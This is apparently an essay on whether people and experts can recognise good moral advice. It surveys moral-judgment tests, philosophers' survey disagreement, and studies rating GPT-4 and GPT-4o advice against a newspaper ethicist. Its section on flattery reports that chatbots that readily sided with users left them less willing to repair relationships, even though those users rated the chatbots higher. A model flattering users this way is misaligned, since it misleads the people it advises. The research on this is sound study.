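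Most people who ask for moral advice have a micromoral problem. The nurse who suggested asking the father about his old friend wanted to spare him grief. Appealing to an ideal for organising society would not have improved her suggestion. Someone who prefers higher-stage reasons might even choose worse advice in a case like this, such as advice based on the universal right to the truth.

### Rating arguments by quality or by agreement

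The German psychologist Georg Lind thought a better test of moral judgment was whether people could appreciate a good argument for a conclusion they rejected. His Moral Competence Test describes two dilemmas. In one, workers break into their company's offices to look for proof that the managers are listening to their conversations. In the other, a doctor gives a dying woman a fatal dose of medicine because she asked for it. People say whether they agree with each decision, then rate six arguments for it and six against, with one on each side for each of Kohlberg's stages.

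The score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the stage of the arguments explains. In a simplified example with four arguments, suppose Anna and Ben both think the doctor was right, and rate each argument from −4 to +4.

| Argument | Anna's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument for the doctor | +4 | +4 |
| Poor argument for the doctor | +2 | −2 |
| Good argument against the doctor | −2 | +2 |
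| Poor argument against the doctor | −4 | −4 |

Anna and Ben both give an average rating of 0, and the squares of each person's four ratings add up to 40. Anna rates the good arguments +1 on average and the poor ones −1, so quality accounts for 4 of the 40 and she scores 10. Ben rates them +3 and −3 on average, so quality accounts for 36 of the 40 and he scores 90. Both prefer the good argument to the poor one on each side, but Anna prefers a poor argument for her own opinion to a good one against it.

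Real people resemble Anna more than Ben. Average scores on Lind's test, including those of university students, commonly fall between 10 and 35. So the quality of an argument, as Kohlberg's stages define it, explains less than half of the variation in how people rate it. Some of the rest comes from whether the argument agrees with their own opinion, and some from carelessness and reactions to particular phrases.

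This is worrying for anyone who must choose between advisers, because they usually have to compare opposing arguments. Anna would be a reasonable judge of two people who both defended the doctor, but a poor judge of a debate between a defender and a critic of the doctor.

Lind's score also has a weakness, because it rewards consistency rather than a preference for better arguments. Someone who always rated Stage 1 arguments highest would score well too. Rest and colleagues adapted the idea for the Defining Issues Test. Lind takes a high score to show moral competence, but they think it shows only that a person has settled on one way of thinking.

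### Judging other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about people as judges. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. People trying to persuade others look for arguments on their own side and don't examine them very hard, since listeners will object to weak ones. Listeners have to be more careful, because a bad argument might mislead them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy and one-sided when producing arguments but fairly good at evaluating other people's.

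Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants answered short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then saw what were supposedly other people's answers and arguments, and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

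About half of the participants noticed the switch. Of those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, which they had found good enough a few minutes earlier.

The participants thought the argument contradicted their own answer, so they may have rejected it out of loyalty to what they believed they had said. This result alone therefore doesn't show that they had become better judges. But they were more likely to reject their own arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, so thinking that an argument came from someone else helped them tell whether it was good.

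This is some of the best evidence that a person can judge arguments better than they produce them, because it uses one person's response to one argument. But the problems were logic problems with correct answers, which is how the researchers knew that participants' judgment had improved, and nobody can score a moral argument that way.

Mercier extended the theory to ethics in *What good is moral reasoning?* (2011). He accepts that people often use moral reasoning to justify what they already feel or to excuse what they have done. But he thinks they can respond to good arguments from others, so groups that discuss a moral question should tend to reach better judgments than their members would alone. This fits the case of the man with the ageing mother, who recognised his colleague's objection at once.

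But people are less open-minded when an argument threatens an opinion they care about. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked participants to put their feelings aside and rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action fairly. Participants still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. The bias was clearest among those who knew the most about politics, so better-informed people are not necessarily fairer judges.

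People also give better reasons for their own side. Nisan and Koriat asked 49 Israeli pupils aged 16 and 17 what someone should do in a series of moral dilemmas. Four weeks later, the pupils reread eight of the dilemmas, but now the person in the story had already made a choice, and the pupils had to give the best justification for it. The choice matched the pupil's own in half of the cases. On a scale where 100 points make up one stage, they averaged 336 when defending a choice they agreed with and 313 when defending one they didn't.

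Nisan and Koriat suggest that people choose whichever option they can justify best. The pupils may instead have found better reasons for an option because they had already chosen it. In either case, someone reading short advice will find it easier to fill in the missing reasons if they agree with it. If the woman deciding about the kidney already leans towards refusing, her minister's remark about the theft may seem to her a complete argument and the retired judge's remark about dialysis an incomplete one.

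## Whether moral experts agree about which answer is better

Moral philosophers should be less prone to this bias than most people, because they spend years studying arguments for views they reject. They also don't have to produce all the arguments themselves. The main arguments for and against eating meat, for example, have been in print for decades, and a specialist can read them all. If good moral reasoning is easy to recognise once someone has produced it, specialists who have read the same arguments should mostly agree about which are better.

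### How philosophers answer moral questions

The largest body of evidence comes from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers ran in late 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy papers, and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, about four-fifths of them in six mainly English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards one or more answers to each question.

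One question was about normative theory, the study of what makes acts right in general. No theory had majority support. Deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good, consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

The forum post *2020 philpapers survey results* gives separate figures for specialists in ethics, but only for those in about 100 departments, most of them highly ranked. These figures cover about 130 normative ethicists, who study moral theories, and about 60 applied ethicists, who study practical moral questions.

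| Answer | All respondents | All philosophers in the 100 departments | Normative ethicists there | Applied ethicists there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32% | 37% | 46% | 56% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 32% | 32% | 38% |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Divert the trolley | 63% | 68% | 70% | 71% |
| Don't divert it | 13% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 48% | 46% | 40% | 33% |
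| Only other animal products are permissible | 26% | 27% | 27% | 23% |
| Neither is permissible | 18% | 21% | 31% | 41% |

Specialists in normative ethics are more likely than other philosophers to favour deontology, but they are still divided. Of these specialists, 27% chose only deontology, 20% only consequentialism and 17% only virtue ethics, while many combined theories. They answered the trolley problem almost exactly as other philosophers did.

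Applied ethicists were about twice as likely as philosophers in general to reject all animal products. Perhaps studying the arguments convinced them, but people who already cared about animals may also be more likely to become applied ethicists. The difference is smaller in the full survey, where Bourget and Chalmers found that 49% of normative ethicists favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents.

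Philosophers were less willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five people than to divert the trolley. 22% would push him, while 56% would not. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* also compare the two answers for 1,401 respondents. Of these, 370 endorsed both diverting the trolley and pushing the man, 690 endorsed diverting but not pushing, and 7 endorsed pushing but not diverting. Nearly everyone who would push the man also accepts that one person may die to save five, so the dispute is about whether pushing him is different from diverting the trolley.

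Philosophers agreed more about some other questions. For example, 82% consider abortion in the first three months of pregnancy permissible and 13% consider it impermissible, while 75% reject capital punishment and 18% accept it.

More time to think doesn't seem to bring philosophers much closer together. Bourget and Chalmers also looked at people who had answered an earlier version of the survey in 2009. For most answers, the balance of opinion in this group moved by less than two percentage points in eleven years. The largest movement on any question was about six points towards leaving the trolley alone, which was the minority view. (Small overall changes could hide larger ones that cancelled out, if similar numbers of people changed their minds in each direction.)

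### What agreement says about reliability

Suppose two experts answer a series of yes-or-no moral questions that have right answers. Each is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. By the same calculation as for a judge and an adviser, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two experts judge independently, are equally accurate and agree 60% of the time, each picks the better answer either about 72% or about 28% of the time. If both experts reversed every answer, a mostly right pair would become mostly wrong but would agree exactly as often. So an observer can't tell from their agreement rate whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong.

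Among philosophers who chose one side in the footbridge case, 72% would not push the man and 28% would. Two of them picked at random would agree 60% of the time. If pushing him is wrong, 72% of them are right, and if he ought to be pushed, 28% are.

The same calculation works for other questions, using the percentages PhilPapers gives for people who chose a single answer. For the question about eating meat, the table combines vegetarians and vegans.

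| Question | Larger side | Its share of those who took a side | Chance that two of them agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early abortion | Permissible | 86% | 76% |
| Trolley | Divert it | 83% | 72% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible | 81% | 69% |
| Footbridge | Don't push | 72% | 60% |
| Eating meat | Permissible | 54% | 50% |

If each question has one right answer, the third column also shows the largest share of these philosophers who could be right. At most 54% of them can be right about meat, which is barely better than tossing a coin. So disagreement limits how reliable experts can be on average. Even if experts agreed, they could all be wrong. The planter's neighbours, for example, would have agreed almost unanimously about the sale.

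Someone with separate grounds for thinking that philosophers are right more often than not can rule out the lower value of p, which gives each philosopher only a 28% chance of being right. More than 1,300 philosophers took a side on the footbridge case, so if their mistakes were also independent of one another, the majority view would almost certainly be correct. Under the lower value of p, it would almost certainly be wrong.

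Philosophers' mistakes are not independent, because they read many of the same books and learn from one another. About 80% of the respondents described themselves as belonging to the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities, and more than half worked in the United States. Many of them first learned about the footbridge case from a teacher who also told them what it was supposed to show.

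Shared training can produce agreement without reliability. Suppose two experts repeat what the same teacher told them on one question in five and guess on the rest. They agree on every question in the first group and on half of the others, so their rate of agreement is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

This is 60% again, but now each expert is right between 40% and 60% of the time, depending on whether the teacher was right. Training can also reduce agreement. If one expert learned to defend Kant and the other to attack him, they may disagree more often than the first formula predicts.

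### Whether order and wording change experts' verdicts

One adviser on the poems gave a different verdict when the man mentioned the patients first. Researchers have looked for the same fault in philosophers. Tobia et al. argue that philosophers' moral intuitions are better than other people's only if irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested the order in which people read moral dilemmas. According to In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here*, they gave 17 dilemmas in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people who were not academics. The dilemmas concerned three disputed distinctions:

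- whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect
- whether it is worse to cause harm than to allow it
- whether someone who causes harm by bad luck is more to blame than someone equally careless who doesn't

The order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more worrying than the change in their verdicts, because people often use principles to correct their reactions to particular cases. Some of the philosophers may have chosen principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

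*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a later experiment in which philosophers were as susceptible to the order and wording of moral cases as other academics. The cases were versions of the trolley problem and a choice between two ways of fighting a disease. In the usual version of the disease case, 600 people are at risk, and one option can be described as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not protect philosophers from the effects of order and wording.

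These effects show that some verdicts are unreliable, but most could still be right. Suppose the share of philosophers who call an act permissible changes by ten percentage points when the order changes. Then at least one philosopher in ten would give a verdict that depends on the order. If the act is either permissible or not, those philosophers are wrong in one of the two orders, so average accuracy can't exceed 95%. It could be much lower, because philosophers who are wrong in both orders don't contribute to the order effect.

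In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) looked for a wider range of effects and found some evidence that experts have an advantage. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each in one of two wordings. In one scenario, a man called Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He can make loud noises to divert it, but it would then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the swimmers being saved in one wording and the fisherman being killed in the other.

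The experiment is a useful test of judging because participants assessed a verdict that someone else had supplied. Across the five scenarios, wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the shark case, the effect was statistically significant only among laypeople, while in a scenario based on the disease case it was significant in both groups.

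The shark result is weak evidence of expertise. A significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. And with five scenarios tested, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) even if wording made no difference. In reply to a comment by Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for multiple tests, although he would bet on a repeat of the experiment confirming it.

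Another commenter thought the wording might be relevant, because describing an act as killing may suggest that the person intends to kill, and people who intend to kill usually do wrong. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants the fisherman dead, so a reader who assumes this has misunderstood the case. If philosophers make that mistake less often, they have a real advantage, but it may come from careful reading rather than moral insight.

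Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may be better than laypeople in some cases, but that nobody can tell in advance which ones. They also note that the two groups gave fairly similar answers overall, whereas experts at chess or mathematics greatly outperform beginners.

### Disagreeing about verdicts but not about everything else

People who give opposite verdicts may still agree about which considerations matter. The survey contains some evidence of this. Among those asked which beings are conscious, 89% accepted that cats are and 4% rejected it, yet philosophers are almost evenly divided about eating meat. Presumably few think cows are less conscious than cats. So most philosophers on both sides would reject a defence of meat-eating that relied on animals having no experiences. They disagree about how much those experiences matter, or about whether one person's refusal to buy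 meat makes any difference to animals.

Philosophers with opposing views can therefore be useful judges of the same argument. Someone who thinks eating meat is permissible can still notice that a particular defence of it contradicts itself. The survey asked for people's views, not for their opinions of particular arguments, so it can't show how often this happens. (Researchers can measure it more directly by asking several philosophers to score the same answers with a rubric.)

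Some apparent disagreement may also come from how the PhilPapers survey worded its questions. It asked what one *ought* to do about the trolley, but someone might think that diverting it and leaving it alone are both permissible. Several people who wrote in their own answer used the word "permissible". Another 8% were undecided, 6% said there was no fact of the matter, and 5% found the question too unclear. Most philosophers would not explain all moral disagreement by denying that there are moral facts, since 62% accept or lean towards moral realism.

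The survey is also a poor guide to how often philosophers agree about moral questions in general. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that at least half of the philosophers they invited would know, and philosophers tend to know the questions they argue about. The survey did not ask easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge for fun. The mix of questions matters because an expert who is right about 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones will be right about 90% of the time if one question in ten is hard, but only about 55% of the time if nine in ten are.

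This is less reassuring for people who want advice, because they also choose hard questions to ask about. The woman deciding about her kidney already knows not to sell her half-brother's medicine. But experts agree on many practical questions that are hard for the person asking. The hospital ethics consultants found that four colleagues with different approaches usually made the same recommendation.

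### Whether some experts can recognise the right answer

On one reading, this disagreement shows that experts can't verify verdicts in hard cases. Eating meat is a good example, because specialists have had plenty of time to find the arguments and criticise each other's. If one side's arguments are clearly better, many of the people best placed to recognise this have failed to do so. They can't have failed only because they didn't think of the arguments, since other people had already supplied them.

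On another reading, some experts recognise the right verdict and others don't. Most of Bentham's contemporaries disagreed with him about punishing sex between men, but that didn't make his judgment unreliable. A philosopher who has studied the arguments about meat for twenty years may likewise be right for good reasons, even if half her colleagues aren't persuaded. The limit of 54% applies to the average philosopher who took a side, so some could be much more reliable than others.

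Both readings can be correct, because the first is about experts as a group and the second is about particular people. But the second is little help to someone deciding whether to give up meat. If they ask a philosopher chosen at random from those who took a side, they have at most a 54% chance of hearing the right answer, and they usually can't identify the more reliable philosophers without already knowing it. The philosopher who is right has a similar problem, because some colleagues who disagree with her have read the same arguments and feel just as sure that they have recognised the better one.

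## What human ratings of AI moral advice show

Since 2023, researchers have asked people to compare moral advice from language models with advice from humans, usually without telling them which is which. Raters have mostly liked the models' advice at least as much. This suggests that the models give good moral advice if people can recognise it, but otherwise shows only what people like to read.

### GPT-4o and the newspaper ethicist

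Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran two such comparisons in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes both. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo or by ordinary participants. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often, though the differences were small.

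The second study compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas, without knowing that some of it came from a machine. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Nuance was the only quality with no clear difference. Participants in both studies could often identify the machine's writing.

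Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that GPT-4o's training data overlap in time with at least some of the columns, so it might have learned from Appiah's own answers to the same letters. It also used more moral and positive language than he did. According to The Decoder, this could explain part of the preference, but not all.

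The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole method. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about long and earnestly. This is a fair point, because raters who don't make an effort will rate advice poorly if it takes effort to appreciate. But it doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, because Marcus trusts Appiah for the thought he puts in and doesn't assess the advice itself.

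### Two earlier comparisons

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had already compared Appiah with GPT-4 in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, using raters who included people with some expertise. They took 20 letters published in his column between May and August 2023, so the version of GPT-4 they used could not have been trained on them. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style and adjusted their instructions until its answers had about the same length and layout as his.

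The raters were 100 people recruited online, 90 business students, and an 18-person panel of academics, pastors and a rabbi. Some scored one reply at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies and chose the more useful one.

| Raters | Average score for Appiah | Average score for GPT-4 | How often they chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
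| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Only the online participants showed a preference too large to attribute to chance, and only when they had to choose between the two advisers. Online participants who scored the replies one at a time rated the advisers almost identically.

The panel's result is too imprecise to show whether experts judge differently from other people. In their later analysis of the same data, Meincke and colleagues give a confidence interval for how often the panel chose GPT-4. Converted into percentages, it runs from about a third of the time to about three-quarters.

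A tie is also hard to interpret. As with the generator–verifier gap, either the two advisers are equally good or the raters can't tell them apart. Terwiesch and Meincke anticipate the objection that random answers would also have produced a tie. They reply that the online participants took 20 to 30 minutes and did show a preference, and that leading academics and clergy are unlikely to have answered at random for $250. This is good evidence that the raters tried, but they could still have judged unreliably.

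GPT-4's answer to one of the letters has a flaw that careful raters might have noticed. A man has been married for ten years to a doctor who works long hours. He lives on a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month, but his spouse thinks he is a consultant. GPT-4 encouraged him to tell the truth, partly because the doctor could have chosen whether to work so strenuously "knowing there was a safety net". But the man writes that his spouse keeps working out of passion for their career, even though he has often told them they don't need to.

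GPT-4's point has some merit, because a consultant's income could stop. But a careful adviser would have addressed what the man said. A rater could find this fault by rereading the letter, without an opinion about honesty in marriage, though the average scores don't show whether any rater did.

The other early comparison was *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). A machine passes a moral Turing test if people can't distinguish its moral answers from a human's. A machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which people say whose answers are more moral.

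Aharoni and colleagues tried both versions on 286 American adults, who read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were serious wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair was GPT-4's first answer, and the other was one of the best answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course.

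Before anyone mentioned AI, the participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities. They chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in about three more pairs than they chose the student, and as the more virtuous author in about one more. Their ratings showed no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. But once the researchers told them that one passage in each pair came from a chatbot, 80% picked it out more than half the time.

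The preference is weak evidence that people can recognise a better moral answer. In the robbery case, both passages condemn the robber, so participants were comparing two explanations of a verdict that hardly anyone would dispute. The advantage was also largest for intelligence, the quality that fluent writing is most likely to suggest.

### Whether style explains the preference

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to people mistaking GPT-4's writing style for better moral thinking.

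The original experiment gives this some support. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how the human and computer passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. But by then the participants knew that a chatbot had written half of the passages, and they may have preferred GPT-4's earlier for reasons other than the differences they described.

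The comparison with Appiah also fits the style explanation. When GPT-4 imitated Appiah, its advantage over him was small and appeared in only one of the three groups. But Appiah is a much more accomplished writer and philosopher than a first-year student, so matching the style was not the only difference between the two studies.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 participants answers to moral and practical dilemmas, written either by people or by older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" predicted whether participants thought a machine had written an answer, but did not directly predict whether they agreed with it. So surface style may sometimes influence people by suggesting who wrote the answer, rather than by making the argument seem better.

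Researchers can't simply remove style, because wording can carry moral content, as it did in the sister's apology. Tone can also be part of giving good advice. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Zhang says that a chatbot's style has to fit the moral situation, and that the most trustworthy chatbot is not necessarily the warmest or the most professional-sounding. A man who has just lost his wife may need gentle advice, so someone who prefers the gentler of two replies to him may be judging well.

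Style is a problem when it raises a reply's rating without making the reply better. None of these results shows how much of the preference for models comes from this effect.

### When nobody has picked out the relevant facts

A person who writes to a newspaper column has already chosen which facts to include, and the robbery case is only one sentence long. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how models do when they must work out themselves which facts matter.

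Their first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some people without philosophical training did five things for each case:

- list its morally relevant features
- say how much each one mattered
- give reasons why they mattered
- reach an overall judgment
- say what else they would want to know

Then 590 people recruited online compared the answers in pairs and said which did better at each task.

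Four of the six models did significantly better than the human answers at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The advantages were modest. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would win about 58% of comparisons with a human answer on the first task, its best result.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished accounts of real situations. They removed language that signalled what was morally important and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. Another 586 people recruited online compared the answers. This time, three models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating a human answer at this fell from about 53% to about 41%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as people.

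Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models' moral competence by highlighting the relevant features in advance. If so, the problem is widespread. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them do this. They judged that only one makes a model extract the relevant features from raw information.

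But the second experiment differed from the first in other ways. Its cases were new to the models, which might have seen the first experiment's published cases during training. Different people wrote the human answers, and most raters lived in Britain instead of North America. So the results don't show how much of the change came from leaving the relevant facts unmarked.

The results do count against the simplest version of the style explanation, that raters just liked the way machines write. The same six models answered under the same instructions in both experiments, so if that were true, raters should have preferred the models' answers both times. Some raters must have been responding to what the answers said about the case.

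The second experiment also included answers by nine professional philosophers. For each case, the researchers selected the best answer from the philosophers and the best from ordinary people. Raters didn't prefer the philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues think this suggests that their non-philosophers reasoned about as well as the professionals.

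Another explanation is that the philosophers reasoned better and the raters couldn't tell. Asking several hundred non-experts doesn't solve this credentials problem. A panel of philosophers could rate the answers instead, but they might prefer answers that sound like philosophy.

The raters agreed only modestly about which answers were better, and less than the published figures suggest. On average, about 72% of the people who compared the same two answers sided with the majority in the first experiment, and 73% in the second. But a small group will usually have a majority even if everyone guesses. With about twelve raters per comparison in the first experiment and about nine in the second, random guessing would have produced majorities averaging 61% and 64%.

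### Who the rater thinks wrote the advice

People also rate advice differently when they know who wrote it. Meincke and colleagues tested this with 642 people and the same 20 letters. One group saw only the letters and chose to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, rather than a human expert, 27% of the time. A second group read the expert's and GPT-4's replies, labelled by source, and picked GPT-4's as the more useful 47% of the time. A third group read the replies without labels and picked GPT-4's 54% of the time.

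The first group said whose advice they wanted, while the others read the advice and said which was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change in the question might explain some of the increase, so reading the advice may not account for all of it.

The difference between the second and third groups is easier to interpret. Both groups read the same replies, and people were randomly assigned to see the labels or not, so the labels made them seven percentage points less likely to choose GPT-4. A reader may reasonably treat the author's identity as evidence about the advice, but a rating that depends on it is not a judgment of the advice alone.

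In four of the dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had read no advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether beachgoers can reserve a spot by leaving their things on it. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Perhaps people like a definite answer, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards and haven't tested it.

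Garcia and colleagues found a similar bias against machines. Participants were less likely to agree with an answer they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote it. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. The experiment with labels avoids this problem.

In the hardest dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with people's. But this measure combined agreement with the verdict and with the justification. The more advanced of the two models was less likely than people to endorse harming one person to save several, and its answers may have been popular because many participants shared its verdict.

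### Flattery and persuasion

Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that GPT-4's advice may have rated well because it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI trained the model partly on human feedback, which may have made it agreeable and wary of controversy. They also point out that average scores penalise controversial advice. If one reply gets 5 out of 7 from everyone, and another gets 7 from half of its readers and 1 from the rest, the first averages 5 and the second 4, even if the second is what the person needed to hear.

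In a 2025 experiment by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot readily took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

People gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to make peace, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on ratings. Some of them may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot did them no harm by saying so. The ratings of Appiah's column are probably less vulnerable to flattery because the raters were reading about strangers, although Terwiesch and Meincke asked them to imagine being in the letter-writer's position. But people may still rate advice about strangers more highly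 because they agree with it, as they do with human arguments about euthanasia or gun control.

Advice can also change the opinions raters use to judge it. Aharoni and colleagues cite research in which advice influenced people's moral judgments to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a language model or a human adviser. In one such experiment, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) had participants read answers from ChatGPT, which sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

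Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is reasonable, so this does not show that the participants were gullible. But people were persuaded of two opposite verdicts, and at most one of them can be correct. Terwiesch writes in Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. If readers come to agree with a reply while reading it and then rate it as morally correct, their ratings may only reflect how convincing the reply was.

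There are also faults that people can't detect by rating each reply once, however carefully they read. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a researcher named Maier warns that models' answers seem compelling but their moral advice is subject to biases and inconsistencies. The man with the poems learned that the order of the facts changed the verdict only because he asked the same adviser twice.

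### What a rating can establish

Ratings are a good way to answer some questions. If a newspaper wants to know whether its readers would find a chatbot's advice useful, asking them is the right method. Blind ratings also show that people who refuse to take moral advice from a machine may like that advice when they don't know its source. A large survey can show that most people prefer one reply to another.

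But none of these studies had a true score u, a separate measure of which advice was better. The online participants chose GPT-4 over Appiah 60% of the time, but they may have done so for very different reasons.

| Whose advice was really better | How people chose | How often they would choose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's in 60% of dilemmas | They always recognised the better reply | 60% |
| GPT-4's in 70% of dilemmas | They picked the better reply three times out of four | 60% |
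| Neither's in any dilemma | A fifth always chose the smoother reply, which was GPT-4's, and the rest guessed | 60% |
| Appiah's in every dilemma | They picked the better reply two times out of five | 60% |

The observed preference is 60% in all four rows, even though people are good judges of moral advice in the first two and worse than chance in the last. A larger sample would measure the 60% more precisely, but it would not show which row is right.

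The models in these studies date from 2022 to early 2025. Current models may give better advice, but they may also write more persuasively. Either change would raise their ratings, so higher ratings for newer models would not show that their advice had improved.

### Planting known defects

Researchers could separate these explanations by deciding in advance which reply is worse. They would take a good reply and write a second version with one serious fault but the same verdict, length and tone.

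The letter about the trust fund would be easy to use. A sound reply would acknowledge that the doctor already knew there was no need to work. A defective version would contradict the letter by saying that the doctor had worked long hours for years to keep the household afloat. For the woman writing a memoir about her brother's addiction, a sound reply would ask whether he felt free to refuse, since he is living in her spare room. The defective version would instead spend the same number of words on how the book might help other families.

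The researchers would also write plain and polished versions of each reply, and ask participants for their own verdict before showing them any replies. Then they could offer choices in which quality, style and agreement with that verdict favor different replies.

| Choice between two replies | Someone judging by quality | Someone judging by style | Someone judging by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
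| Sound or defective, both plain, same verdict | Sound | No preference | No preference |
| Plain or polished, both sound, same verdict | No preference | Polished | No preference |
| Plain and sound, or polished and defective, same verdict | Sound | Defective | No preference |
| Sound but against the participant's view, or defective but in favour of it, both plain | Sound | No preference | Defective |

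Real people would be influenced by all three, and the experiment would measure how much. Suppose 80% choose the sound reply when both are plain, but only 45% choose it when the defective one is polished. Then many people can recognise the defect but overlook or forgive it when the reply is polished. If only 50% choose the sound reply when both are plain, they aren't recognising the defect at all.

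If people saw two nearly identical replies side by side, they would focus on the one sentence that differs. To avoid this, the researchers could paraphrase the rest, or show each version to different people and compare the ratings. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite human answers, or people rewrite a model's, to make the style more consistent. Someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed a reason.

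None of the studies compared raters' judgments with moral advice that the same raters had written. A better experiment would ask each participant to answer some of the letters first. If many people who overlook the brother's situation in their own advice still reject a reply that overlooks it, they are better at judging than at producing. The researchers could also point out the fault to half of the participants. Some people agree with any criticism, so others should receive an equally confident criticism of a sound reply. If participants accept the real objections and reject the false ones, this would support Christiano's claim that people can confirm a flaw they couldn't have found. (Researchers could give LLM judges the same replies.)

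The hardest part is deciding what counts as a defect. Few would dispute that a false statement about the letter is one. For omissions, the researchers could ask reviewers who disagree about the verdict and count only the omissions that all of them consider serious. For example, reviewers who disagree about whether the memoir should be published may still agree that an adviser has to ask about the brother's consent.

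Such reviewers could not confirm that a reply gives too much weight to one consideration, because they would disagree about the right weight, just as they disagree about the verdict. So the experiment could show how well people screen moral advice, but not how well they rank careful replies.

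## Whether language models judge moral answers better than they write them

Language models are in one respect easier to study than people, because a researcher can have a model answer the same question a hundred times and then, in a new conversation, judge those answers without any memory of having written them. Most experiments of this kind use questions with known answers, so they measure the difference between judging and writing answers in subjects other than ethics.

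### Recognising and supplying facts

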